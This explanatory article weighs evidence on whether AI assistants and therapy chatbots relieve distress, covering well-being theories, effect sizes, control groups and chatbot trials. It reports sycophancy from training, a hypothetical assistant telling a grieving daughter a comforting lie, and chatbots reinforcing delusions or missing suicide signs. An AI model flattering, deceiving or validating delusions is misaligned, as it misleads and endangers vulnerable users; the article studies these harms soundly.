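# Whether AI systems can help people reduce unnecessary suffering and increase well-being

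## What would count as AI helping people suffer less or live better?

An AI assistant is a general-purpose AI system, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, that converses in ordinary language to answer questions and carry out tasks. People ask these systems about homework and spreadsheets, and also about symptoms, arguments and bad nights. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by July 2025 it had about 700 million weekly users, close to a tenth of the world's adults, according to *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025).

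Whether all this use leaves people better off depends partly on facts, which trials and records can settle, and partly on what "better off" means. Someone can enjoy an assistant, use it daily and rate its answers highly, yet be as depressed at the end of the year as they would have been without it. A claim that AI helps therefore needs some account of what is good for a person and a comparison with how that person would otherwise have fared.

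### How assistants work and what people ask of them

Developers usually train the language model behind an assistant in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. In post-training, developers adjust it to produce good answers, which often means answers that people approve of. In one common method, human raters compare pairs of answers, a separate model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and developers tune the assistant to score well with that model. The raters don't see what happens to people who follow the answers. This hardly matters for a question about unblocking a drain, but for a question about leaving a marriage, the answer that reads best may be quite different from the one that turns out best. Raters may also favour answers that agree with them. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia,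 2026) shows mathematically how training can then amplify this bias into sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice.

To learn what people use ChatGPT for, Chatterji and colleagues had a language model sort messages from about 1.1 million conversations by topic. Practical guidance was the largest category, at 28.8% of messages, as quoted in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026). This category covers advice tailored to the user, such as a running plan suited to their fitness, whereas a request for the Boston Marathon's qualifying times counts as "seeking information". Tutoring, which is part of practical guidance, made up 10.2% of all messages, and relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9%. *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo,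 2026), an analysis of OpenAI's data files, gives practical guidance a similar share, 28.1%, in September 2026. It also reports that the share of work-related requests fell from 51.6% to 32.2% in a little over two years.

The 1.9% amounts to about 50 million messages a day, because ChatGPT handled about 2.6 billion consumer messages a day in June 2025. The share also depends on how the classifier defines its categories. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* covers 3.4 million conversations that an opt-in panel of Americans shared with researchers. A classifier checked every conversation for health content and found it in 22%. Emotional support was the largest kind, at a fifth of those, or about 4% of all conversations. A separate study of India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, also titled *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), found health and wellness prominent in personal use in all four countries.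 These counts don't measure whether anyone felt better afterwards.

### Three accounts of well-being

Philosophers use "well-being" to mean how well a person's life goes for that person. It covers what is good in itself, not things like money, which are good only for what they bring. Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) makes this distinction and, following the philosopher Derek Parfit, sorts theories of well-being into three families.

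Hedonists hold that well-being is the balance of pleasure over pain. The best-known objection comes from Robert Nozick, who imagined a machine that could give a person any experiences they liked for the rest of their life, such as writing a great novel, without the person knowing that none of it was real. Many people would refuse to plug in, which suggests that they care about more than how things feel. Hedonists reply that this reluctance is an intuition that may be mistaken, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* warns against dismissing hedonism after only a brief look at the objection.

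Desire theorists hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. On this view, the experience machine fails someone who wants to write a novel, because they would only seem to write one. The theory has difficulty with desires that are not worth having. Parfit imagines a free and plentiful drug that gives no pleasure but creates a strong craving for it every morning. Taking it would satisfy many desires, but few people would think it improved a life. Desire theorists can respond by counting only desires about one's life as a whole, or only desires the person would still have if fully informed.

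Objective list theorists hold that certain things are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. Their lists usually include knowledge and friendship, and some add autonomy, which means making informed choices about one's own life. Critics call the theory elitist. A compromise view holds that the listed items benefit a person only when that person also enjoys or wants them.

The three theories judge a comforting falsehood differently. Suppose a man had chest pain in the evening and died in the night, and his daughter, who was with him, asks an assistant whether calling an ambulance at once would have saved him. It might well have, but the assistant replies that nothing could have changed the outcome. She believes it, starts sleeping again, and never learns otherwise. For a hedonist, she is better off as long as the false belief does no harm later, such as leading her to ignore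 someone else's chest pain. For a desire theorist, it depends on what she wanted. If she wanted the truth, she did not get it, however satisfied she feels. An objective list theorist who counts knowledge as a good will have to weigh the relief she gained against the knowledge she lost.

A depression questionnaire used in a trial would record an improvement whichever of these views is correct. But the three theories disagree less often than the example suggests. Severe depression is painful, people who have it want to be rid of it, and it gets in the way of friendship and achievement, so all three count its relief as a gain. They disagree mainly about false comfort, dependence and lost autonomy, where a person may feel fine and still be missing something.

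### Avoidable suffering, and whether it comes first

"Unnecessary" suffering here means suffering that existing knowledge or resources could prevent or relieve at acceptable cost. Examples include depression that goes untreated for months because the therapist has a long waiting list, and pain from a treatable disease that a doctor missed. Other suffering is part of things people would not want to be without. Grief, for example, follows from attachment, and a bereaved person might not want a cure for it.

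Both halves of the definition are open to argument. An acceptable cost can involve more than money, including side effects, other people's time and, for the daughter above, the loss of a true picture of what happened. Available knowledge also changes. Before the 1840s surgeons had no effective anaesthesia, so the agony of an amputation was unavoidable, but within a few years much of it could be prevented. Often the knowledge exists but has not reached the person who needs it. In the Rutgers panel, health questions made up their largest share of conversations at around five and six in the morning, when few clinics are open.

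Some philosophers think that relieving suffering should take priority over adding happiness. Karl Popper argued in 1945 that suffering makes a direct moral appeal for help, and that there is no similar call to increase the happiness of someone who is doing well anyway. The strictest form of this view, negative utilitarianism, counts only the reduction of suffering. R. N. Smart raised the main objection to it in 1958. He argued that a ruler who could destroy all of humanity instantly and painlessly would have a duty to do it, since no suffering would remain. Defenders can add that people have a right not to be killed, but then their view no longer counts only the reduction of suffering.

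A milder version gives suffering extra weight without making it the only thing that counts. A moderate weight avoids Smart's conclusion, but supporters then have to say what the weight is, and no one has a convincing way to set it. The milder version still seems more defensible, and it can change how we judge an AI assistant. If an assistant made ten million contented people slightly more cheerful but made a thousand desperate people even worse off, the total effect might be positive on a plain sum and negative on a weighted one. The average change in well-being would not, by itself, reveal the harm to the desperate people.

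### Measuring distress, and the size of a change

Nearly all the trials rely on short questionnaires that people fill in about themselves.

| Measure | What respondents rate | Range | How to read it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PHQ-9 | Nine symptoms of depression over the past two weeks, each from 0 to 3 | 0–27 | 10 or more suggests at least moderate depression |
| GAD-7 | Seven symptoms of anxiety over the past two weeks, each from 0 to 3 | 0–21 | 10 or more suggests at least moderate anxiety |
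| UCLA Loneliness Scale | Twenty items on isolation and closeness, each from 1 to 4 | 20–80 | Higher means lonelier; shorter versions exist |
| Life satisfaction | Often a single question about life as a whole | Usually 0–10 | Higher means more satisfied |

PHQ-9 and GAD-7 are screening tools, and a high score is a reason for a clinician to look further. They are closest to hedonism, although PHQ-9 also covers sleep, appetite and concentration. Life satisfaction is closer to a desire theory, because people judge their lives against what they want from them. No standard questionnaire measures whether someone's beliefs are true or their choices are their own. On all four measures, people who know they received the treatment may give the answers they think the researchers hope for.

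A two-point fall on PHQ-9 can't be compared directly with a two-point fall on a loneliness scale. To compare them, researchers divide the difference between two groups' average scores by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. The result is the effect size, written *d* or *g*. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If PHQ-9 scores in a population have a standard deviation of 5 points, an effect size of 0.2 is a difference of one point.

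The effect can also be expressed as the chance that a randomly chosen treated person is doing better than a randomly chosen untreated one. Suppose scores in both groups follow a bell curve with the same spread. Measured in standard deviations of those scores, the gap between the two people averages 0.2 in favour of the treated one and, because both people vary, has a standard deviation of √2, about 1.41. The probability that the gap is above zero is Φ(0.2/1.41), or about 56%, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A treatment with no effect would give 50%, a medium effect 64% and a large one 71%.

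The 56% is not the share of people the treatment helped. An average gain of one point could mean that everybody gained one point, that one person in five gained five points and the rest gained nothing, or that many people improved a lot while a few got markedly worse. Careful trials therefore also count the people who got markedly worse.

### Better than what?

Whether an AI helps people depends on how the same people would have fared without it. People who talk to an assistant every evening may be lonelier than people who do not, but researchers cannot tell from a survey taken at one moment whether the assistant makes people lonely or lonely people seek it out. Zhao and colleagues describe two possibilities. An assistant might save its users time, some of which they then spend with friends, or it might replace the colleague or sister they would otherwise have asked.

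Researchers can't observe the same person both with and without an assistant, so they use randomised trials, which assign people by chance to a treatment or a comparison group. With enough people, chance makes the groups similar at the start in loneliness, income and everything else, including things nobody thought to measure. Researchers can then attribute a later difference to the treatment. Most such trials give people something, but Zhao and colleagues blocked AI assistants for 625 regular ChatGPT users, for either two weeks or a single day. Loneliness fell by a tenth of a standard deviation more in the two-week group. A trial like this measures the effect of AI on people who already use it regularly, which may be quite different from its effect on new users.

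The comparison group needs as much scrutiny as the treatment. In many trials of mental health treatments it is a waiting list, whose members get the treatment once the study is over. People tend to sign up when they feel at their worst, and many would improve anyway. Randomisation accounts for this because it happens in both groups, but it doesn't account for other things that come with being treated, such as attention, a routine and the expectation of getting better. People on the list have none of these, and some may put off seeking other help because they expect treatment later. An active control gives the comparison group some other activity or support, which provides much of what the waiting list lacks.

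The choice of comparison group can change the measured effect a great deal. *Outcomes of Psychological Therapies for Prisoners With Mental Health Problems* pooled trials of therapy in prisons and found an effect of 0.71 against waiting lists and 0.21 against active controls. If we pick one treated prisoner and one from the control group at random, the treated prisoner does better 69% of the time in the first case and 56% in the second. These were different trials of different therapies, so the control group may not explain the whole gap. But *Exploring the efficacy of psychotherapies for depression*, which ran 4,281 meta-analyses on every reasonable selection of studies, also found larger effects wherever the comparison was a waiting list. In *The overestimation of the effect sizes of psychotherapies for depression*, Cuijpers, Miguel and colleagues (2024) regard this inflation as well established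 but its exact causes as unclear.

Active controls can cause the opposite error. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by the UK government's AI Security Institute in which most participants discussed a problem with GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, while the control group chatted with it about hobbies. The researchers chose this control to separate the effect of discussing a problem from that of a pleasant conversation with a machine, and it does that well. But if pleasant conversation is what helps, both groups improve, the trial shows no difference, and a reader may wrongly conclude that the AI did nothing. The hobby chats also included advice, and 59.5% of that group later reported following some of it.

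The right control group depends on what a person would have done without the AI. If they would have had no help, the AI should be compared with no help. A waiting list is close to that, though it may somewhat overstate the AI's benefit. Neither comparison is relevant to someone who would have phoned a friend.

### Small effects on very many people

An effect too small to matter to any one patient can matter across a population. In a hypothetical example, 100 million people use an assistant, 10% of them score above the PHQ-9 cutoff for moderate depression, and using the assistant lowers depression by an average of 0.02 standard deviations, a tenth of what researchers call a small effect. If scores follow a bell curve and everyone shifts equally, the share above the cutoff falls to about 9.65%, or roughly 350,000 fewer people with at least moderate symptoms. An increase in depression of the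 same size would add about as many.

An ordinary trial would be too small to detect either result. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.02, researchers would need about 39,000 people in each group. With 1,000 in each, they can reliably detect only effects of about 0.125 or more, which is six times as large. "No significant effect" in a trial of that size is therefore compatible with a great deal of good or harm. People who quote such a result as proof of safety or uselessness are overreading it.

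Rare harms are even harder to detect. Suppose an assistant pushes one user in 10,000 into a serious crisis (again, an invented figure). That would be 10,000 people among 100 million users, yet a trial with 1,000 people using the assistant would have about a 90% chance of including no such case. Evidence about these harms has to come from other sources, such as company records, clinicians' reports or studies of very large numbers of conversations.

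### Four routes to a benefit

AI could reduce suffering or raise well-being in four ways, and the fair comparison differs for each. The most obvious is conversation, where a distressed or lonely person gets relief from the act of talking to an assistant. The alternative may be a therapist, a friend, a diary or nobody.

Judging by the ChatGPT figures, advice is by far the more common use. A person who asks about a rash, a debt or a difficult employer benefits only if the answer is right and they act on it sensibly. Without the assistant, they might have searched the web, asked a relative or let the matter drop.

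AI can also support professionals. A radiologist who reads scans with an AI system may catch a cancer they would otherwise have missed, and the patient may never know the system was involved. The benefit would be any reduction in missed diagnoses, complications and deaths compared with the same radiologist working alone. These outcomes don't depend on questionnaire answers.

The last way AI can help is through discoveries and services that reach people who never use an assistant, such as a drug that researchers find sooner or a flood warning that gives a village another day to move. It is hardest here to establish what would have happened without AI. Someone else might have found the drug a few years later, in which case the benefit is the suffering avoided in those years. Usage statistics leave out everyone helped this way, such as a farmer who gets the warning and moves the animals in time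 without ever messaging a chatbot.

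## Does talking to an AI relieve mental distress, and when does it make it worse?

Most people with a mental illness receive no treatment. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) cites figures showing that about one person in seven met the criteria for a mental disorder in 2021, and that even in high-income countries fewer than half of adults with a mental illness get any treatment. The treatment people get is often inadequate. Only 23% of people with depression in high-income countries, and 8% in low- and lower-middle-income countries, receive care that meets a minimum standard. Waits for mental health services average more than three months.

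Software could reach many more people than therapists can. A chatbot can hold thousands of conversations at once, costs little to run and is available at any hour. Some people also find a machine easier to confide in. Kuta and colleagues cite research in which people who thought they were talking to a computer were less afraid of being judged, and more willing to show sadness, than people who thought a human was operating it. That could matter a lot, because shame keeps many people away from therapy. According to *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (Cachia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), 41% of the more than 80,000 American students surveyed in 2024 believed others would judge them for seeking help, though only 7% said they would judge someone else.

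A treatment that is cheap, private and always available may still not work, and if it is harmful, easy access means it will harm more people. Companies and universities have therefore begun to run randomised trials of chatbots built for mental health. These chatbots run on different instructions from general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, and staff often monitor their conversations.

### What happens in a session

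Many of these chatbots deliver cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a standard treatment for depression and anxiety. CBT is based on the idea that people's feelings depend partly on how they interpret events, so correcting distorted interpretations and changing unhelpful habits can relieve distress. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) lists the exercises in these chatbots. One exercise sorts an experience into an activating event, a belief about the event and the consequences of that belief.

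Suppose a man's manager cancels their weekly meeting. He decides he is about to lose his job, feels sick with worry and stays in bed all Saturday. The chatbot first asks what happened and how he feels. It helps him separate the event (a cancelled meeting) from his belief (she is going to sack him) and the consequences (the worry and the lost Saturday). Then it asks for evidence for and against the belief. Perhaps the manager cancelled everyone's meetings that week, or praised his work on Tuesday. He writes down a conclusion that fits the evidence, for example that he doesn't know why she cancelled and can ask her on Monday. Therapists call this step cognitive restructuring. The chatbot may go on to behavioural activation, which means planning a small, worthwhile activity such as a walk with a friend, because depressed people tend to stop doing things that used to lift their mood. At the next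 session it asks how the walk went.

ChatMind, the app that Kuta and colleagues tested, delivers solution-focused therapy, which focuses less on the causes of a problem. The app asks what the problem is and what the person hopes for, then helps them find one small step that would improve things. Separate software scans the messages for references to self-harm or suicide and directs the person to a national helpline if it finds any.

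Older chatbots follow a script, matching what the person types to a reply that the developers wrote in advance. The developers can therefore check every reply, but the man with the cancelled meeting may get a generic one. Of the ten trials that Yuan and colleagues pooled, eight tested scripted chatbots. Generative chatbots use a language model to compose each reply. Developers can steer the model with written instructions or by training it on example dialogues, but they can't read its replies before the user does.

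A chatbot that writes its own replies may still fail to fit them to the person. *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions but struggle* (Dolan, 2026) describes research in which psychologists scored a chatbot's live sessions on a scale meant for human therapists. The chatbot did very well on empathy but did not consistently adapt its CBT techniques to the individual. Clients would probably notice the warmth right away, but they might never learn that an exercise was wrong for them.

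### Therabot and Rosie

The first randomised trial of a therapy chatbot compared Woebot, a scripted program, with written information about depression. After two weeks, students who used Woebot had improved more on depression (effect size about 0.44) but not on anxiety, according to *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots*.

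Therabot is a generative chatbot whose developers drew on dialogues between expert therapists and patients. Heinz, Mackin and colleagues recruited 210 adults who had depression, generalised anxiety disorder or a high risk of an eating disorder. They gave 106 of them Therabot for four weeks, with a daily reminder to use it, and put the other 104 on a waiting list. Depression scores fell by an average of 6.13 points in the Therabot group and 2.63 points in the waiting-list group. Four weeks later, after the reminders had stopped, the average falls had grown to 7.93 and 4.22 points, according to Gallagher (2026), in *Generative AI Chatbot Shows No Postpartum Mental Health Benefit*.

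People on the waiting list improved without a chatbot, so roughly two-fifths of the improvement in the Therabot group would probably have happened anyway. The remaining 3.5 points are the estimated benefit of getting Therabot instead of waiting. That is a sizeable difference for four weeks, although it includes any gains from daily reminders and from expecting to get better.

The trial's results also reflect the work of the research staff. According to a summary by C4TBH, a research centre for technology in behavioural health, staff intervened 15 times over safety concerns, such as a participant expressing suicidal thoughts. That is about one intervention for every seven of the 106 people in the group, though some may have needed more than one. Staff also corrected 13 inappropriate replies, including some that gave medical advice. The trial is therefore good evidence that the chatbot can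 help when people supervise it, but weaker evidence that it can help on its own. Participants used Therabot for about six hours on average and rated their "therapeutic alliance" with it, meaning the sense of a bond and shared goals, about as highly as outpatients rate theirs with a human therapist.

By contrast, a 2026 trial in *JAMA Network Open* found that Rosie, a generative chatbot for maternal health, made almost no difference to anxiety or depression. Norell and colleagues enrolled 400 Americans from racial and ethnic minority groups who were pregnant or had a baby under six months old. Half got access to Rosie, and half joined a monthly children's book club. A year later, the Rosie group scored 0.10 points higher on the GAD-7 anxiety questionnaire and 0.23 points lower on the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire than the book club group. The confidence interval for depression ran from 1.05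 points better to 0.59 points worse, so an average benefit even half the size of Therabot's is unlikely.

The most important difference between the trials is probably how severe participants' symptoms were at the start. Everyone in the Therabot trial had clinically significant symptoms. In the Rosie trial, the median PHQ-9 score was 3 out of 27, so at least half of the participants could not have improved by 3.5 points, and Rosie could do little more for them than prevent a decline.

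The control groups differed too. People in the book club received something every month and could contact the study staff, which the researchers think may have narrowed the gap. Rosie also had a different purpose. Participants used it to ask questions, and the researchers paid them 50 cents per question. Getting an answer about infant sleep is not much like taking a course of CBT. It is unlikely that an early benefit faded over the year, because the researchers found no benefit in the measurements they took along the way either.

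In a secondary result, participants who were pregnant when they enrolled reported 40% more pregnancy complications at 12 months if they had the Rosie chatbot than if they did not. The difference did not appear in the analysis of repeated measurements, and the researchers suggest that it could be due to chance or to chatbot users having learned to recognise symptoms. Participants who used Rosie more also had higher anxiety scores, but this may be because anxious parents have more questions.

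Rosie's result therefore doesn't contradict Therabot's. A therapy chatbot may help people who are ill even though giving a health chatbot to new parents who are mostly well doesn't make them measurably less depressed a year later.

### Comparisons with group therapy and with ChatGPT

A waiting list is a weak comparison, and a few researchers have used stronger ones. In Israel, Shoshani compared a generative chatbot called KAI with face-to-face group therapy and a waiting list among 995 university students with psychological distress. ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026) reports that after 12 weeks, students with the chatbot scored 2.17 points lower on anxiety than those in group therapy and 2.15 points lower than those on the waiting list. They also scored about two points lower on depression than those on the waiting list. Most of these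 differences remained three months after treatment ended. The chatbot had no detectable effect on symptoms of post-traumatic stress.

This is weak evidence that AI beats human therapists, because group therapy did no better for anxiety than the waiting list. The chatbot group was 2.17 points ahead of group therapy and 2.15 points ahead of the waiting list. Something may have gone wrong with the groups, such as poor attendance or a format that did not suit these students, or group therapy may not have been much use for this kind of distress. However, well-being rose by about three points more in group therapy than on the waiting list. The comparison with the waiting list is more informative here, and it favours the chatbot.

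In an earlier trial, Woebot was no worse than a clinician-led CBT group at reducing depression after four weeks. *Digital Conversational Agents for the Mental Health of Treatment-Seeking Youth* describes the trial but gives no effect size. Neither trial compared a chatbot with weekly one-to-one therapy, which many people on waiting lists are hoping to get.

Kuta and colleagues tested whether a specialised chatbot is necessary. They assigned 147 adults to the specialised chatbot ChatMind, to ordinary ChatGPT or to no intervention for three weeks. The ChatGPT group had nine conversations, with instructions to treat it like a therapist and talk about whatever was bothering them. Both chatbots reduced depression scores on the PHQ-9 compared with no intervention, with effect sizes of 0.47 for ChatMind and 0.44 for ChatGPT. Neither produced a significant change in anxiety, in well-being or on a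 second depression scale. The difference between the two chatbots was close to zero.

This might mean that the therapeutic technique adds nothing and the benefit comes from putting a problem into words for an attentive listener, but the trial is too small to establish that. With 44 people in one group and 60 in the other, a simple comparison would reliably detect only a difference of roughly half a standard deviation or more, so ChatMind could be moderately better or worse than ChatGPT. Only 39% of people completed all nine ChatMind sessions, against a 62% completion rate in the ChatGPT group, and this may have offset any advantage of ChatMind's more structured programme.

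### Apps that do more than talk

Many mental health apps combine a chatbot with other features, which makes it harder to tell what the AI contributes. One of the largest trials took place in Mexico. According to Zijtregtop, in *Can AI-Powered Mental Health Apps Improve Well-Being*, Angelucci, Fabregas and Vazquez recruited 1,964 women with at least mild distress and gave half of them free access to Mindsurf, an app with a mood diary, guided audio exercises, self-assessments and a chatbot limited to CBT-related topics. Company staff reviewed worrying messages.

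Over six months, the women with the app improved about 0.3 standard deviations more than the others. The share with at least moderate depression was 12.6 percentage points lower, and the share with at least moderate anxiety was 8.7 points lower. They also slept more and missed fewer days of work. These results are better than most apps achieve, and six months is longer than most trials last.

The share of women using Mindsurf fell from 82% in the first week to 22% by three months, yet the benefits lasted. Women given extended access used the app more but did not improve any further. This fits the idea that people learn a few skills early on and then no longer need the app. It also means that a company can't treat heavy use of its app as evidence that people are benefiting.

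Women in Mexico with access to the Mindsurf app were five percentage points more likely to use psychotherapy, contrary to the common worry that people will settle for an app and never see a therapist. The increase was mainly among those who had been most distressed at the start. The app may have helped them recognise that they needed more help than it could give.

Flourish, a well-being app for students, had more modest effects. Its chatbot, Sunnie, asks about the user's mood, talks it over and suggests an activity, often a social one, such as complimenting someone. Cachia and colleagues studied 486 undergraduates at three American institutions, giving some the app and putting the rest on a waiting list. After six weeks, the app's users reported more positive feelings than the students on the waiting list, with an effect size of 0.33, and their loneliness had fallen slightly faster. Depression,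 anxiety and stress did not change significantly. Most of the students were not ill, and they used the app for perhaps 5 to 20 minutes a week, so large changes would have been surprising.

Even these gains warrant caution. Several results only just passed the usual test of statistical significance, and the researchers measured many outcomes. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes Flourish and sit on its board, and a third holds shares in it. Those who collected the data at the three institutions had no such ties.

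### Results from many trials together

*Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a meta-analysis from the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* that combines the results of 20 randomised trials of generative AI, giving more weight to the more precise trials. The average effect on depression was 0.21 in favour of the AI, which is small by the usual convention. The effect on anxiety was 0.14 and not statistically significant.

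The depression result is fragile. The trials' findings varied more than chance would explain, and the standard calculation can then make the average look more certain than it is. When the researchers used a stricter method that accounts for this variation, the confidence interval widened to include zero. They also judged that 14 of the 20 trials had a high risk of bias and only two had a low risk. Few trials followed people for more than three months, and few reported much about safety.

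Other reviews cover different sets of trials. In the table, a negative number means fewer symptoms in the chatbot group, and the figures in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

| Review | Trials | Depression | Anxiety |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meta-analysis summarised by Yesil | 20 trials of generative AI | −0.21 (−0.41 to −0.02) | −0.14 (−0.31 to 0.02) |
| Yuan and colleagues | 10 trials of CBT chatbots, mostly scripted | −0.40 (−0.62 to −0.17) | −0.03 (−0.15 to 0.09) |

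Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Therapeutic Interaction Features of AI Chatbots in Depression Interventions*, pooled 11 trials and found a larger average effect on depression (0.46), but results varied so much between trials that it was not statistically significant. They estimated that the true effect in a new trial could range from a very large benefit (1.50) to a moderate harm (0.58). Whether chatbots relieve depression therefore seems to depend heavily on which chatbot is used, who uses it and what it is compared with.

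*Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) grouped trials with university students by type of control. Chatbots reduced depression by 0.41 and anxiety by 0.44 compared with waiting lists and other low-intensity controls. They showed no benefit over active controls, and the estimates slightly favored those controls.

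This looks like the pattern in trials of human therapy, where effects shrink once the control group gets some attention too. But the evidence with active controls comes from two small trials, both of which compared a scripted chatbot called MYLO with ELIZA, a very early chatbot that picks out key words and turns them into open-ended questions. The confidence interval for depression runs from a benefit of 0.58 to a harm of 0.91, and Shao and colleagues rate this evidence as very uncertain. The trials provide almost no evidence on how a modern generative chatbot would compare with a good self-help book or a weekly phone call from a volunteer.

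For a person with moderate depression who faces a three-month wait for therapy, the weak comparison is also the relevant one. A small improvement would be worth having if the tool cost little and did not stop them from starting therapy later. The evidence supports offering a monitored chatbot in that situation, but not using one to replace a therapist the person could otherwise see.

Nearly all of these trials tested language models that were current in 2024 or 2025, or older scripted programs. Newer models are more capable, so the pooled averages may understate what a good tool could do now. But a more capable model can also be more persuasive when it is wrong.

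### Missed crises and reinforced delusions

If a client mentions giving away a much-loved dog and putting the house in order, a therapist will probably ask about suicide, but a chatbot might congratulate the client on getting organised. Researchers test how often chatbots miss such warning signs by writing messages from imaginary patients and having clinicians grade the replies.

*A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) covers 119 articles on harm, including many of these tests. Chatbots usually gave adequate safety information when asked about suicide. But they sometimes judged cases more or less serious than professionals did, and their replies could be inconsistent, incomplete or potentially harmful. Quality varied widely across 14 popular chatbots. Some replies were risky for people with eating disorders, for whom ordinary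 dieting advice can be dangerous.

When researchers test chatbots with invented messages, they normally start a fresh conversation, but a real user may have months of chat history, and replies can get worse as a conversation goes on. Researchers also can't tell from these tests whether a real person would ignore a bad reply or act on it. Of the 29 studies of chatbots as mental health support, 18 used invented messages and only two examined conversations with patients. Diel and colleagues found no research that established whether bad replies made users' mental health worse.

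Delusions pose a different problem, because the danger is a chatbot that is too agreeable. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, propose that AI psychosis arises when a vulnerable person intensively uses a chatbot prone to sycophancy and hallucination (presenting false statements as fact). For example, a woman who has barely slept for a week and has begun to think that car number plates contain messages for her might ask a chatbot whether a certain sequence could mean something. The chatbot might agree that the pattern is striking and make up a code that explains it. She would then come back more convinced, with more number plates, and its next reply would build on what they had already agreed.

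A friend would probably have changed the subject or phoned her sister. The chatbot can't check the car park, and it will keep replying for as long as she writes. Its patient, warm replies can help an ashamed student open up, but they can also keep this woman talking about number plates until morning.

In one test that Diel and colleagues describe, researchers wrote messages from imaginary users whose beliefs became steadily more delusional. Chatbots reinforced the beliefs to varying degrees, and did so more when the user hinted at a delusion than when the user stated it outright. A model that responds well to "I am the Messiah" may therefore still go along with a delusion that the user only hints at. Of the seven articles on what the press calls "AI psychosis", this was the only one with any such testing, and the other six were theoretical.

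*It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes clinicians' concern that a minority of users drift towards delusion or suicidal crisis over days or weeks. Each reply may look harmless by itself. If they are right, tests that grade single replies will miss much of the danger, and developers need to look at how a person changes over many conversations.

Clinicians have published a few patients' cases in the medical literature. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* describes a patient whose chatbot supported their delusions. The clinicians did not consider the chatbot the main cause of the psychosis, which followed drug use, but they thought it was one of several things that affected the patient's behaviour, engagement with treatment and mental state. They recommend that doctors ask about chatbot use as they would ask about work and relationships,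 and that some patients agree to a plan that restricts chatbot access while they are acutely ill. A case like this shows that a chatbot can support a real patient's delusions, but not how the illness would have developed without the chatbot or how many other patients have had the same experience.

### Alleged deaths, and how common harm is

The most serious allegations concern suicide. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, a review of press reports, found at least three suicides or suicide attempts in which relatives or clinicians believed that a chatbot had played a part. In one case, a teenager died after months of conversation with a chatbot that lacked effective safeguards. The reviewers warn that they relied on journalists' accounts. Newspapers are much more likely to report a death than a conversation with a chatbot that calmed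 someone down.

*Generative AI Chatbots Could Take Over Our Emotional Lives* notes that the family of a teenager who died by suicide sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters and companions. Other lawsuits, including suits against OpenAI, accuse chatbots of reinforcing suicidal thoughts. Diel and colleagues describe these claims as allegations on which no court has ruled. A chat log can prove what a chatbot wrote, but it is much harder to establish whether the person would have lived without the chatbot, because people who are already suicidal may be the most likely to confide in one at length.

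OpenAI has acknowledged gaps in its safeguards, and in October 2025 it updated ChatGPT with protections meant to stop harmful conversations from escalating. Diel and colleagues note that early independent analyses found risks of harm even after the update. They add that a new model can remove old problems and introduce others, so a safety test of last year's version may not apply to this year's.

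OpenAI also estimates that about 0.15% of its users, or more than a million people, show signs of severe distress such as suicidal thoughts or delusions. The estimate comes from OpenAI's own automatic classifiers, and nobody outside the company has checked it.

This number counts people who are in distress while using ChatGPT, whatever the cause, though people sometimes quote it as though ChatGPT had harmed a million users. Any service with hundreds of millions of users will have many people in distress among them. In the student survey that Cachia and colleagues cite, 11% of respondents had considered suicide in the past year. The estimate does show how much depends on the quality of the replies. For example, if 1% of a million people in severe distress got a reply that made things worse, and 10% got one that persuaded them to call someone, that would be 10,000 and 100,000 people respectively.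 Both percentages are invented, as researchers have not measured either share.

Trial results are more reassuring. In the Israeli student trial, 4 of the 336 people with the chatbot had a brief increase in distress, compared with 5 of the 331 in group therapy, and nobody had a serious adverse event. But a group of 336 is too small to rule out rare harms. The Mexican researchers found no evidence of harm in a larger group of women, who used an app where people reviewed worrying messages.

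Trials also tend to exclude the people most at risk or monitor them closely. Kuta and colleagues excluded anyone in psychiatric treatment, and staff in the Therabot trial stepped in when a participant seemed to be in danger. Many of the worst reported cases involve someone using a general-purpose assistant or companion chatbot alone for hours at a time, without a clinician knowing. A good safety record in trials is therefore weak evidence of how people in that situation will fare.

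## Do everyday AI advice and companionship improve people's lives?

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson et al., 2025) reports a survey of 2,028 British adults. In the past year, a third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support, and 4% did so every day. Most of these users turned to a general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT rather than a therapy chatbot. Far fewer used a companion app such as Replika or Character.AI, whose chatbots play a friend, a partner or a fictional character.

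People also ask AI assistants for advice about a bad back, a dull job or a brother who has stopped calling, and good answers to any of these could greatly improve a person's life.

### One conversation about a personal problem

In July 2025, Luettgau and colleagues ran the UK AI Security Institute's trial of everyday AI advice with 2,302 people who were broadly representative of the UK population. Each person chose a subject (health, careers or relationships), answered 16 questions about it and then talked with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Luettgau and colleagues randomly assigned each person to one of nine versions of the conversation.

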